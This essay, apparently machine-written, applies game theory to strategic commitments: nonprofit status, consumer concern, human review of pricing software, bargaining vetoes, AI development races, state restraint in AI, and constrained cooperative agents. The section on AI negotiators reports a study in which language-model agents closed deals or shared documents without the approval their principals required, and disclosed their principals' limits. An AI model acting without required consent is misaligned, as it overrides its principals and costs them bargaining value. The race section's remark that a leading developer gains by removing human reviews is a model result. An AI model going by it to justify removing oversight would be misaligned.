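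A founder may gain from tighter restrictions. If a strict board reduced the value of a dollar of perks to 25 cents, quality would rise to 8 and the price to 160, and the founder's net gain would double to 16. Many nonprofits have donors on their boards, or ties to religions that discourage luxury, and Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that both help limit perks. But a founder who got almost nothing from the surplus would choose for-profit status.

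The model also explains why people make unrestricted gifts to nonprofits. Such a gift to a for-profit firm goes to the owner and leaves quality at 2. The founder of a nonprofit spends it on perks, and the more perks the founder already has, the less another dollar of them is worth. If a gift lowered that value from 50 cents to 40, the founder would raise quality from 4 to 5. Gifts have less effect when the organization is already rich, so some wealthy nonprofits may have a reason to keep themselves short of cash, for example by limiting annual spending from their endowments.

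Sellers often have cheaper ways to reassure customers than becoming nonprofits. Diamond sellers can have their stones certified (by an institute, itself a nonprofit), and patients can get a second opinion if they doubt a doctor. Glaeser and Shleifer expect nonprofit status to matter most where cheating would do great harm, customers can't easily switch, or the organization needs donations.

### How the promise can fail

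The founder could collect 80 from customers, convert the nonprofit into a for-profit firm and deliver a quality of 2. That would bring a net gain of 44 instead of 8. If customers expected this, they would pay only 40. American hospitals sometimes convert, but the law restricts what the new firm can do with the profits. Glaeser and Shleifer therefore consider nonprofit status a fairly credible commitment, though they acknowledge some abuses.

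Insiders can also weaken the commitment without converting. In *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms*, Glaeser (2002) found significant signs that elite workers had captured hospitals, museums, universities and churches. If insiders in the example could turn each dollar of surplus into pay and comforts worth 90 cents to them, quality would fall to 2.2 and the price to 44, little better than in a for-profit firm. Glaeser still thought these organizations performed their basic missions reasonably well, probably because they had to compete.

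*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026) argues more broadly that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. Lowering quality saves effort as well as money, and a ban on distributing the surplus doesn't stop managers from benefiting by working less. Suppose the effort needed for each point of quality also reduces the founder's payoff by 1.5. Quality then falls to 1.25 in the for-profit firm and 2.5 in the nonprofit, so the nonprofit still provides twice as much. Quality falls to zero in both only if the reduction is at least 4 per point, enough to fully offset the founder's concern for reputation and conscience.

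The article's point about imitation is harder to answer. It argues that inefficient, untrustworthy providers give up even less than others by becoming nonprofits. For example, a cheat who delivers nothing of value, feels no remorse and wastes 20 on overheads would keep 20 as a for-profit firm paid 40. As a nonprofit paid 80, the same cheat would have a surplus of 60, worth 30 in perks.

If customers can't tell cheats from honest nonprofits, they will pay for the average quality. Once more than a tenth of nonprofits are cheats, the price falls below 72 and honest founders would do better with for-profit firms. Cheats would still gain from nonprofit status until the price fell to 60, so honest founders would give it up first. Honest founders will therefore choose nonprofit status only if inspectors, watchful donors or the threat of a damaged reputation keep most of the cheats out.

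Direct comparisons of quality are inconclusive. Some studies found little if any difference between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals. Glaeser and Shleifer reply that quality a court can't verify is also hard for a researcher to measure. That is reasonable, but it makes their theory difficult to test. They also report that nonprofit hospitals that spent a larger share of revenue on wages were less likely to convert to for-profit status. This fits the idea that nonprofit status reassures doctors and other staff, but it is little evidence about whether it reassures patients.

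Hwang and Lund (2025) ask why nonprofits have spread through so many industries, and doubt that Hansmann's theory of contract failure fully explains it. Comparing sellers has become easier since Hansmann wrote, and customers who can do so easily have less need for the nonprofit form to protect them.

Benefit corporations, a form that several AI companies have adopted, offer less protection of this kind. They commit to a public purpose but can still pay dividends. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, the owner of such a company would value a dollar of surplus at a full dollar and choose a quality of 2, like the owner of any other for-profit firm. Any extra reassurance has to come from the legal duty to pursue the public purpose, and customers generally can't sue to enforce that duty.

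### Concern for consumers as an aggressive commitment

A concern for consumers can also raise a firm's profit even when no customer will pay more because of it. In the quantity market where each unit costs 40 to make, suppose firm 1's manager maximizes profit plus one third of buyers' benefit beyond what they pay (half the square of total output), while firm 2's manager maximizes profit alone.

When total output is 45, another unit adds about 45 to buyers' benefit, so firm 1's manager behaves as if each unit earned a bonus of 15. An owner facing a profit-seeking rival would choose the same sales bonus, so the result is also the same, and firm 1 earns 450 while firm 2 earns 225. The concern for buyers is an aggressive commitment, even though it sounds gentle, because it costs the rival almost half its profit.

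In *Socially responsible firms and endogenous choice of strategic incentives*, Kopel and Brand (2012) studied competition between a firm with a given level of concern for consumers and one that seeks only profit, where both can also hire managers. The concern increases the firm's profit if it isn't too strong. In the simpler example here, firm 1 would earn less than the original 400 if it counted more than 60% of buyers' benefit.

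If both owners choose how much their firms care about buyers' benefit, they face the same prisoner's dilemma as with sales bonuses. In the model in *Why Firms Should Care for all Consumers* (Planer-Friedrich and Sahm, 2015), each firm's objective includes about 22% of buyers' benefit. With the figures used here, each firm makes 23.4 units and earns 308, compared with 400 if neither cared and 288 with sales bonuses. Buyers' benefit is 1,097, compared with 800 if neither cared and 1,152 with sales bonuses.

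Competition is milder than with sales bonuses because, as with market-share bonuses, managers cut output less when a rival expands. The implied bonus grows with total output, so a manager with this concern cuts only 0.44 units for each unit the rival adds.

Caring only about one's own customers has a much harsher effect. *Why firms should care for customers* (Königstein and Müller, 2001) used the indirect evolutionary approach to show that this narrower concern can benefit a firm. But Planer-Friedrich and Sahm show that if two firms selling identical products both adopt it, they earn nothing. When a rival expands, such a firm loses customers and so has less reason to produce, which makes it cut output more than a profit-seeking firm would. Each owner can exploit this by giving its own customers more weight. The best reply to a weight of 0 is ½, the best reply to ½ is ⅔, and the best reply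 to ⅔ is ¾. The weights keep rising towards 1, where price equals cost. If owners can choose between the two kinds of concern, caring about all consumers is better whatever the rival does.

Even universal concern can leave customers worse off if it drives firms out of the market. *Strategic (Corporate) Social Responsibility* (Planer-Friedrich, 2020), a thesis that includes joint work with Sahm, gives an example that can be adapted to this market. If each firm has a fixed cost of 130, the market can support four profit-seeking firms, which together make 48 units and charge 52. If firms choose how much to care, it can support only two, which together make 46.8 units and charge 53.2.

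An incumbent can also use a concern for consumers to keep a rival out. Suppose a monopolist faces a potential entrant whose entry cost is 300. If the monopolist sought only profit, the entrant could adopt its own concern for consumers and earn 450 before the entry cost, leaving the monopolist with 225. If the monopolist first commits to counting a quarter of buyers' benefit alongside its profit, the entrant can earn at most 289 before the entry cost and stays out. The monopolist then makes 34.3 units and earns 882, compared with 30 units and 900 if it sought only profit and faced no rival. Unlike the market-share bonus in Vickers's model, this commitment requires the monopolist to charge customers a slightly lower price.

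Planer-Friedrich finds that when firms set prices, owners choose no concern for consumers, because it would commit their firms to charging less. In the price-setting market that Potters and Yang used, if a firm added a third of buyers' benefit to its objective, its profit would fall from 44.4 to 39.6. Its rival's profit would fall further, to 36.7, so the commitment would serve only a firm willing to lose profit to hurt its rival more.

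In *Strategic Corporate Social Responsibility Activities and Corporate Governance in Imperfectly Competitive Markets*, Manasakis, Mitrokostas and Petrakis (2012) model customers who are willing to pay for responsible production but can't check whether a firm practises it. The firm's owner can make a promise to produce responsibly believable through the choice of manager.

Researchers have found positive, negative and neutral relationships between responsible policies and profit. Planer-Friedrich suggests that differences between markets may explain the disagreement. These relationships can't show whether a binding commitment raised profits, because firms also adopt responsible policies when they are already doing well.

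### Green contracts and green missions

Linking managers' pay to emissions can also commit a firm to producing more. Buccella, Fanti and Gori, in *"Green" managerial delegation theory*, studied two polluting firms whose owners can use such contracts. In equilibrium, the owners reward managers for emitting more, which encourages them to produce more because emissions rise with output.

But a government that sets the emissions tax to maximize social welfare will also respond to the contract. If both firms use it, the government raises the tax just enough to cancel the managers' incentive. Output and pollution are the same as with profit-seeking managers, but the firms pay more tax. Profits fall by about 7% at one level of environmental damage for which each owner would choose the contract. If the owners used ordinary sales contracts instead, output would be 15% higher and emissions 5% higher.

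An environmental commitment can be profitable without being aggressive if rivals gain by copying it. *Strategic Leadership in Corporate Social Responsibility* considers clean technology that is expensive for a firm to adopt alone but cheaper once several have, for instance because they learn from each other. Suppose the dirty process costs 12 a unit, while the clean one costs 14 if one firm uses it and 10 if both do. A firm that cares only about cost won't switch unless it expects the other to switch too. If one firm's mission commits it to the clean process regardless, the other can cut its cost from 12 to 10 by following, which also lowers the first firm's cost from 14 to 10. If the other doesn't follow, the first firm still pays 14.

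## When requiring human control could help a firm against rivals

A firm might promise that a person will approve every order, price or contract its software proposes. The promise is worth making if customers will pay enough extra for it. If they don't care, it can be profitable only by changing how rivals behave. That effect depends on whether human control raises the cost of each unit, slows the firm down or stops it from doing certain things.

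### What a review costs

In the quantity market where each unit costs 40 to make, two profit-seeking firms earn 400 each. Suppose firm 1 commits to having a person review every unit, at a cost of 6 per unit. Firm 1 cuts its output from 20 units to 16, firm 2 expands from 20 to 22, and the price rises to 62. Firm 1's profit falls to 256, while firm 2's rises to 484.

The cost of the reviews accounts for 96 of the 144 that firm 1 loses. If the reviews were free but made the manager just as cautious, firm 1 would still make 16 units and earn 352. It would lose the other 48 because the rival expands when firm 1 holds back. Customers would have to pay 6 more for each reviewed unit to bring firm 1's profit back to 400.

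Reviews are more likely to help a firm in the price market. In the version that Potters and Yang used, production costs nothing, and both firms charge 6.67 and earn 44.4. If reviews add 2 to firm 1's cost per unit, it charges 7.86 and firm 2 raises its price to 7.14. The cost of the reviews would have lowered firm 1's profit by 12.3 if firm 2 had not reacted. Firm 2's price increase recovers 2.2 of that, so firm 1 earns 34.3. If the reviews made firm 1 charge 7.86 without costing anything, it would earn 46.0.

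The most profitable price that firm 1 could commit to is 8.24, which would earn it 46.1. Restraint can add no more than about 1.7 to its profit, or 4%, so any review that costs more than this in total loses money. One pricing manager on a fixed salary might cost less than that, but a review that adds noticeably to the cost of every sale would cost more.

Reviews may also save a firm more than they cost by catching mistakes. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026) summarizes research on managers who can override an algorithm's recommended prices. Their oversight can improve pricing but can also backfire, partly because each override changes the sales data the algorithm learns from. A firm whose reviewers catch enough mistakes would want reviews even if it had no rivals.

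### The person may say yes

Requiring a person's approval doesn't necessarily restrain a firm. Suppose firm 1 announces that it won't charge less than 8.24 without a manager's approval. If firm 2 believes the price will stay at 8.24, it charges 7.29. But firm 1 could then earn 47.9 by cutting its price to 6.92, and a manager whose pay depends on profit would approve the cut. If firm 2 expects this, it charges 6.67, as it would without the rule.

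The rule therefore works only if the approver is slow to act or wants something other than profit. In the second case, the approver is another manager, so the rule is an ordinary case of strategic delegation.

Human control can weaken a commitment that software would otherwise provide. In the German experiment with a pricing algorithm that kept prices high, Normann and colleagues found that participants delegated more often when they could override the algorithm, but the override also let them cut prices when the algorithm would have kept them high.

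### Pricing at human speed

A slow approval process is a more believable restraint, because it stops a firm from changing its price quickly even when the approver wants to. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) gives an example in which each firm's sales equal 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price, and production again costs nothing. If both firms set prices once a week, each charges 1 and earns a profit of 1.

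Now suppose firm 2 buys software that lets it change its price again halfway through the week. If firm 1 undercuts firm 2 on Monday, it has the advantage for only half a week before firm 2 responds. Firm 1 therefore has less reason to undercut, and charges 1.20. Firm 2 charges 1.10. Firm 1 earns 1.08 and firm 2 earns 1.21, so both earn more than when they were equally slow.

Firm 1's strategy depends on being unable to react to firm 2's price. Once firm 2 has set its price at 1.10, firm 1 could raise its profit from 1.08 to 1.10 by cutting its own price to 1.05. A rule that every price change must wait for a weekly meeting would prevent the cut, provided nobody can call an emergency meeting.

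If firm 2's software could respond instantly, firm 1 would charge 1.50 and earn 1.125, while firm 2 would charge 1.25 and earn 1.56. Both firms' gains grow as firm 2 gets faster, but firm 2's gain grows more.

Whether firm 1 should bind itself to human pricing depends on how fast each firm would otherwise be. When both firms are fast, they again earn 1 each, and Brown and MacKay calculate that either would give up as much as 8% of its profit to become the slower one. When both are slow, either would give up as much as 21% to become the faster one. A firm that expects to be the only fast one should therefore not bind itself.

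A firm that doesn't know what its rival will choose may do better by committing to slow pricing. If the two firms choose their speeds at the same time and neither can predict the other's choice, in equilibrium each chooses the fast technology 72% of the time and earns 1.06 on average. A firm that publicly commits to slow pricing before its rival decides can expect 1.08, because the rival will then choose to be fast. The gain is small, but the firm also avoids paying for software that would be useless if both had it.

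Brown and MacKay found similar differences in speed among the five largest online sellers of allergy medicines in their data. Two could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily and two changed them only weekly. After a weekly seller changed a price, the fastest seller changed its own price for that product 13% more often over the next three days than it otherwise would have. The daily seller charged about 10% more than the fastest seller for identical products, and the weekly sellers charged about 30% more.

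Slow sellers might charge more for other reasons, such as having more loyal customers, though Brown and MacKay found that shipping costs were not the main explanation. In their simulation of this market, the differences in pricing technology raised average prices by an estimated 5% and profits by 10%, and lowered the benefit to consumers by 4%.

### The petrol retailer that lost its data

A legal settlement in Australia provides better evidence, because it slowed down only one firm. Five large petrol retailers shared their prices every 15 or 30 minutes through a private company, Informed Sources. The competition authority objected, and one retailer left the service as part of the settlement. Informed Sources then collected that retailer's prices by hand, so the other four could still follow its prices closely, but the retailer could no longer follow theirs.

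In *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) found that the retailer that left began to change its prices less often than its rivals. Its margin rose by 5.9 cents a litre and theirs by 3.4 cents, increases of around 50%. It lost a third of its market share, yet its profit rose by an estimated 4%. The other retailers' profits rose by 38% to 77%.

The prices come directly from daily records, but the profits depend on a model of where drivers buy fuel, so the 4% gain is much less certain than the rise in margins. Still, the results match the theory closely: the slow firm did slightly better than before but much worse than its rivals, and drivers paid for both its gain and theirs. An executive whose board watches market share might be fired despite the extra 4%.

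The retailer reacted slowly because it had lost information, but a slow human approval process would delay its reactions in much the same way. The case also shows that the strategy can work even if the slow firm doesn't understand it, as long as its rivals can see that it is slow.

### A faster rival can take nearly all the gain

A rival with fast software may also commit to a pricing rule for a long time. *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) gives an example in which two equally fast firms each charge 1 and earn 0.75. If one firm becomes much faster, it earns 0.82 and the slow firm earns 0.76.

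Now suppose the fast firm can also commit to its algorithm. The algorithm charges 1.93 as long as the slow firm charges 2.15. If the slow firm charges anything else, the algorithm immediately switches to whatever price is best for the fast firm. The slow firm earns 0.76 by charging 2.15, which is also the most it could earn at any other price. The fast firm earns 1.21, more than the 1 it would earn if the two firms colluded and shared the market equally. Brown and MacKay show that such an outcome can be worse for customers than collusion.

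The slow firm is still no worse off than if both were equally fast. But its gain is less than 2%, which wouldn't cover much of the cost of a review process, while the fast firm gains 61%.

Human pricing could also disrupt collusion between algorithms that have learned to keep prices high. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026) simulated pricing algorithms in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* and found that they colluded less when they changed their prices at different times, though collusion largely survived when each algorithm could see its rival's current price. If a market's high prices depend on algorithms changing prices at the same time, a firm that switches to irregular human pricing may lower its own profit as well as its rivals'.

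A rule that slows all firms equally may have the opposite effect. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices once a day, all at the same time. Conjeaud and colleagues report that most academic research has linked the rule to higher prices and tacit collusion.

### When removing human checks pays

The case for human control is much weaker when firms' choices are strategic substitutes. Suppose both firms in the earlier quantity market have checks that cost nothing but make their managers act as if each unit cost 6 more to produce. Each firm can keep or remove its checks.

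| | Firm 2 keeps its checks | Firm 2 removes its checks |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 keeps its checks** | 432, 432 | 352, 484 |
| **Firm 1 removes its checks** | 484, 352 | 400, 400 |

The owners face the same prisoner's dilemma as with sales bonuses, so both remove their checks. A law requiring checks at both firms would raise each firm's profit from 400 to 432, at their customers' expense. But if the checks actually cost 6 a unit, two firms that kept them would earn only 324 each, and both would be better off if neither had them.

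An owner may want to go further and remove anyone who could restrain the software later. A Stackelberg leader in this market makes 30 units and earns 450, but only if nobody can cut its output afterwards. Once firm 2 has settled on 15 units, a person overseeing firm 1's software would want to cut firm 1's output to 22.5, because that would raise its profit to 506.

The speed of learning matters in a similar way. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two firms whose algorithms gradually learn to move from a high price to a low one. Each firm chooses how fast its algorithm learns. If undercutting is more profitable when the rival's price is high than when it is low, a faster algorithm also slows the rival's learning, and each firm wants its algorithm to learn as fast as possible.

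If undercutting pays more when the rival's price is already low, faster learning by one firm makes the other learn faster too. A firm may then prefer to learn somewhat slowly so that prices stay high for longer. In one numerical example, the best speed is 91% of the rival's, which supports slowing software down slightly but gives little reason to make it wait for a committee's decision.

People tend to hold back against a rival labelled as a machine, which gives owners another reason to remove human checks. But removing them is a serious risk, because if both firms committed their software to making 30 units, the price would fall to 40 and neither would make a profit.

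### Negotiators who need someone's consent

Human approval can be more useful when a firm bargains with a rival than when it competes with one. Suppose two firms can earn 100 together from a joint venture. Without a deal, firm 1 would earn 30 and firm 2 nothing. Firm 2 makes one final offer. If firm 1's negotiator can accept it alone, firm 2 offers just over 30 and keeps the rest. If firm 1's board must also approve the deal and is certain to reject anything below 60, firm 2 offers 60 and keeps 40.

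Schelling had noticed this advantage in international negotiation. Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) developed it into the idea of a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with another country and also needs ratification at home. Putnam called the set of agreements that could win ratification a negotiator's win-set. A small win-set can help the negotiator hold out for better terms, but if the two sides' win-sets don't overlap, no agreement is possible. Before the Falklands War, for instance, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements that failed for domestic reasons.

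The joint venture would fail in the same way if firm 2's board also insisted on 60. It could also fail if firm 2 doubted that firm 1's board would insist on 60. Suppose firm 2 thinks the board will insist on 60 with probability *q* and will otherwise accept 30. Offering 60 leaves firm 2 with a certain 40, while offering 30 leaves it with 70 if the board accepts. Firm 2 offers 60 only if *q* is above 43%. If firm 2 thinks *q* is 40%, it offers 30. If the board does insist on 60, it rejects the offer, and firm 1 is left with 30.

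*International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar, 2001) models negotiations in which both sides face constraints at home. A negotiator with a high constraint gets a better deal than if neither side had one, as long as the other side's constraint is low or medium. With incomplete information, the opposite can happen. *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023) describes how a hawkish leader who expects to renegotiate from a strong position after an election may reject a deal now that would benefit both countries.

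Some field evidence suggests that constraints help negotiators. Meunier and co-authors attribute the European Union's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to the institutions that constrain its negotiators. *Bringing Parliaments Back In* (König and Slapin, 2004) reports signs that hawkish parliaments strengthened their governments' bargaining positions in the talks on the EU's Amsterdam Treaty. But countries with strict parliaments also differ in other ways, and studies of signed treaties can leave out talks that failed.

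### Tests with AI negotiators

Experiments with language models show how a veto can prevent a bad deal without producing a good one. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had three copies of a model each represent a different group. One copy proposed a plan, and all three voted on it. The groups' interests conflicted in 12 games, each played in two versions. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 proposals in these games passed, and all 15 left some group worse off than no deal would have. When all three had to agree, only two proposals passed, and both benefited every group.

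In one later game, the three groups would receive 41, 42 and 42 points if they failed to agree. The second group's representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, and the second representative vetoed it, so the groups received their no-agreement amounts. The veto left the second group with 9 points more than the offer, but 16 fewer than the plan it had asked for, because the proposer ignored the obvious prospect of a veto.

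Ali then showed some proposers how many groups would gain from each plan. Deals that benefited everyone rose from 6 in 60 games to 31 in 60, although the voters' incentives had not changed. The power to refuse therefore helps only against an opponent who anticipates the refusal. An owner who relies on this power should make sure that the other side's software accounts for it.

The agent must also get consent when it is required. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 language models as negotiators for people who had to approve certain deals and disclosures. Depending on the model, the agent made a deal or shared a document without the required approval in 2% to 23% of negotiations. An opponent who knew this would have good reason to keep pressing the agent.

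Many of the models also revealed the worst terms their principal would accept. In Liu's tests with a simple rule-based agent, a single sentence disclosing that limit reduced the agent's share of the available gain from 70% to zero. Liu had programmed the opponent to exploit such disclosures, and real opponents may do so less consistently. The result is consistent with Schelling, because firm 1 in the joint venture gets 30 if it reveals that it would accept 30, and gains only by making itself unable to accept less than 60.

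Holding out can easily lose the deal. A rule-based agent that never conceded drove its opponent to walk away in 97% of Liu's scenarios. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, also found that aggressive agents in a large tournament sometimes won strong terms but reached an impasse more often. A tight budget may be a gentler constraint. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found that AI buyers resisted high prices more when they had less to spend.

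### Whether a rival slows down in a race

Developers of AI may also compete to be first. The best-known model of such a race is *Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2013). Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest capability minus care wins, and its level of care is the probability that its AI doesn't cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger can increase when there are more teams, when they are more hostile to each other, or when they know more about each other's capabilities.

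Suppose one of two teams is ahead by 0.3. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, the other's safe victory at 0.4 and a disaster at 0. In equilibrium, the leader chooses a care level of 0.5 and wins. If it took more care, the other team could overtake it and still be careful enough to make winning worthwhile. The leader's expected payoff is 0.5 and the other team's is 0.2.

If the leader publicly commits to a care level of 1, the laggard raises its own level from 0.2 to just under 0.7, because it no longer has to rush to win. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 30%, but the leader's payoff drops to 0.28.

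If the laggard binds itself instead, the leader has no reason to rush either and also chooses a care level of 1. There is no disaster, the laggard's payoff doubles to 0.4, and the leader's doubles to 1. The laggard gains only because it places some value on a safe victory by the other team.

Teams may also have to pay for speed. Suppose two developers compete for a prize of 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total effort. A unit of effort costs the leader 1 and the laggard 2. The leader chooses 22.2 units and earns 44.4 on average, while the laggard chooses 11.1 and earns 11.1. What happens when one of them binds itself depends on which one it is:

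| Commitment | Leader's effort | Laggard's effort | Leader's profit | Laggard's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2 | 11.1 | 44.4 | 11.1 |
| Leader slows down | 16 | 12.3 | 40.6 | 18.9 |
| Laggard slows down | 18.8 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 12.5 |
| Leader speeds up | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |

If the leader slows down, the laggard sees a better chance of winning and speeds up, but if the laggard slows down, the leader can relax. Avinash Dixit showed in 1987 that a favourite generally gains by committing to more effort and an underdog by committing to less. A developer that is behind may therefore profit from a binding human review, while one that is ahead would do better to remove such reviews and discourage its rivals.

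These models assume that everyone knows who is ahead and can see what each developer has promised. They also cover only commitments made by one side. In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), The Anh Han, Tom Lenaerts and colleagues modelled developers who could make binding agreements to act safely, with penalties for those who broke them. Such agreements led to socially beneficial outcomes in short races, where safety is otherwise hardest to maintain.

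### Restraint between states

A state that is ahead in AI may have a stronger reason for restraint than a company does, because its rivals might attack it. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They don't assume that AI would make such a threat possible, because a rival government that only feared one might still strike first. The strategy resembles that of Gelman and Salop's newcomer, which stays small so that the dominant firm has less reason to fight it.

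The first obstacle is that power would shift. Breaking a promise may harm a country today, but a country that could dominate all others might no longer care about its reputation or fear punishment. Patell and Guest therefore doubt that public promises would be enough. Spending money to show goodwill would work even less well, because an aggressive state would spend just as much to avoid an attack and then exploit its advantage.

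A more promising method is for the United States to place assets in escrow, losing them if it broke its promise. But the assets would have to be worth more than the gains from domination. If AI made the country vastly richer, a sum that looks enormous today might be too small to deter it.

The second obstacle is that intentions can change. A rival that trusts the current government may not trust the next one, or may expect power to corrupt the people who hold it. Regular diplomacy can provide new evidence about a government's aims, but not about what it would want after gaining an overwhelming advantage.

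A rival is easier to reassure if it is unsure whether AI will give the United States the power to threaten its survival. Suppose the rival will strike first only if it sees more than a 15% chance that the United States will make such a threat. If it is certain that the United States will gain the power, then to hold back it must see at most a 15% chance that the United States will use it. If it sees only a 40% chance that the United States will gain the power, it can tolerate a 37.5% chance that the United States would then use it. Partial reassurance might then be enough, and it might need to last only until the rival catches up.

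The firmest commitment would be to build AI systems that refuse to help threaten another country, whoever asks. Developers can't yet make systems refuse reliably, and to be reassured, a rival would also need to know that there were no secret systems without the restriction. The restriction would have to survive in later systems that the first ones helped to design. Patell and Guest warn that this could mean deliberately making AI systems' goals hard to change, when humans' ability to change those goals may be essential for preventing accidents.

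## AI agents that are built to cooperate

A company can commit itself by using an AI agent that cannot do certain things. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argued that such agents will generally lose to less constrained ones because they have fewer options. An agent told never to break the law must give up some profits available to an agent told only not to get caught. The second agent can still obey the law whenever that is more profitable. Companies will therefore tend to copy the less constrained agent.

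This argument includes the direct disadvantage of a constraint but not its strategic effect. Ao and Wu's model includes both. In it, people want the constrained AI because of how others respond to it, but the constrained AI eventually dies out.

### A choice between two AIs

People meet at random in pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma once, with these payoffs for each player:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
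|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Selfish people care only about these payoffs, so they always defect if they can. The rest are conditional cooperators, who get extra satisfaction worth 3 when both sides cooperate. Mutual cooperation is therefore worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they would get by defecting against a cooperator. Nobody can see which type another person is.

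Without AI, a conditional cooperator gains 1 by cooperating with someone who cooperates and loses 1 by cooperating with someone who defects. Cooperation is therefore worth the risk only if conditional cooperators make up at least half the population. If they make up 30%, everyone defects and gets a payoff of 1.

Suppose everyone acts through an AI agent. One kind of AI can only cooperate, and the other leaves the choice to its user. Each person sees which kind the other has chosen before they play. A conditional cooperator who meets someone with the first kind knows the other side will cooperate, so they cooperate too. A selfish person in the same position defects and gets 5.

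If conditional cooperators are 30% of the population, the first of them to adopt the constrained AI gains 5 in three meetings out of ten, because mutual defection becomes mutual cooperation. In the other seven, the adopter loses 1 to a selfish person, so the average gain is 0.8 per meeting. Adoption is worthwhile whenever conditional cooperators are more than one sixth of the population, far fewer than the half required for cooperation without AI.

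Not all conditional cooperators adopt the constrained AI. Those with the unconstrained AI can already cooperate with adopters, so adopting helps only in meetings with conditional cooperators who haven't adopted. The gain shrinks as adoption spreads and reaches zero when about 53% of conditional cooperators, or 16% of the whole population, use the constrained AI.

### How the constraint loses its users

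Leaving out the extra satisfaction, people who use the constrained AI average 0.90, and conditional cooperators who don't use it average 1.32. The two groups together average 1.10, slightly more than the 1 that everyone got without AI. But selfish people average 1.64, because they can exploit anyone who uses the constrained AI.

Ao and Wu use the indirect evolutionary approach, so the extra satisfaction doesn't help a type spread. The table shows what happens if each type multiplies in proportion to its average payoff.

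| Generation | Conditional cooperators' share of the population | Share of them using the constrained AI | Their average payoff | Selfish people's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 30% | 53% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| **2** | 22% | 30% | 0.99 | 1.27 |
| **3** | 18% | 11% | 0.99 | 1.08 |
| **4** | 17% | 2% | 1.00 | 1.02 |

The share of conditional cooperators falls from 30% and settles at one sixth, where nobody wants the constrained AI any more. Everyone then defects and earns 1, as they did before the AI was introduced. Without the AI, the share would have stayed at 30%, because both types would have earned the same. Ao and Wu call the technology self-liquidating because it shrinks the group that wanted it.

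Users of the constrained AI can be better off than they would be without it and still die out, because selfish people do even better. If conditional cooperators start at 40% of the population, for example, those who use the AI gain from it but have an average payoff of 1.20, compared with 2.12 for selfish people.

In the earlier price market, visible restraint could spread because even a profit-seeking rival raised its own price in response. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, however, a selfish player does best by defecting whatever the other player does. The constraint therefore leads only conditional cooperators to cooperate, and it benefits selfish people most, although they give nothing in return.

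### Hidden constraints, leaky constraints and the right to refuse

Ao and Wu then relaxed three of the model's assumptions, the first being that people can always see each other's AI. A hidden constraint still prevents its user from defecting, but it gives no one else a reason to cooperate. If people see the other side's AI only half the time, adoption stops once conditional cooperators fall to one third of the population, instead of one sixth. Poor visibility makes the constraint less useful but leaves more conditional cooperators, because fewer of them expose themselves to exploitation.

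Constraints may well be hard to see in practice. Ao and Wu mention the Agent2Agent protocol, in which an AI agent publishes a card that lists details such as its provider, version and capabilities but doesn't certify what the agent is unable to do.

Occasional failure of the constraint has the opposite effect. Suppose it fails one time in five, and other people know this but can't tell when it has happened. Conditional cooperators will still cooperate with the AI's users, who are very likely to cooperate back. But when the constraint fails, the users can protect themselves or take advantage of the other side. This makes the AI more attractive, so more people adopt it until conditional cooperators are down to 14% of the population. With these payoffs, Ao and Wu's result covers failure rates below one third. If the constraint failed more often, selfish people might want the AI too.

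The third assumption is that people must deal with whomever they meet. Suppose instead that either person can refuse after seeing the other's AI, in which case each gets 0.5. Then there is an equilibrium in which everyone uses the constrained AI and refuses to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish people use it because otherwise nobody would deal with them. Both types earn 3, so selection no longer favors either type. This equilibrium exists however few conditional cooperators there are.

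Reaching that equilibrium may be difficult. The first person to refuse everyone who has an unconstrained AI would get only 0.5, compared with 1 from mutual defection. Once more than a sixth of the population had adopted this policy, even selfish people would gain by adopting it too. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes more generally that an agent's value to a buyer depends on which agents other buyers have.

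Other equilibria are worse. Suppose conditional cooperators are 10% of the population, and all of them adopt the constrained AI while no selfish people do. The conditional cooperators deal only with each other and earn 0.75 on average. Selfish people mostly meet and defect against each other, and earn 0.95 on average. Nobody exploits the conditional cooperators, but they still earn less, because refusing to deal leaves them with less than mutual defection would. Without the right to refuse, no conditional cooperators would have adopted the constrained AI when they were so small a share of the population, and both types would have earned 1.

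### Programs that read each other

The constrained AI is easy to exploit because it cooperates with everyone. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed how software could cooperate more selectively. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. If both submit a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against all others, each player earns 3. A player who submits anything else instead faces defection and earns at most 1. Two selfish players can therefore cooperate even if they meet only once.

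Tennenholtz also proved that programs of this kind can support a very wide range of outcomes, as Fershtman and colleagues had shown for observable contracts. Some of these outcomes are lopsided, such as one program always cooperating while the other defects half the time, which gives their owners average payoffs of 1.5 and 4. The first owner would accept this if any change to their program would make the other always defect, since the first owner would then get at most 1.

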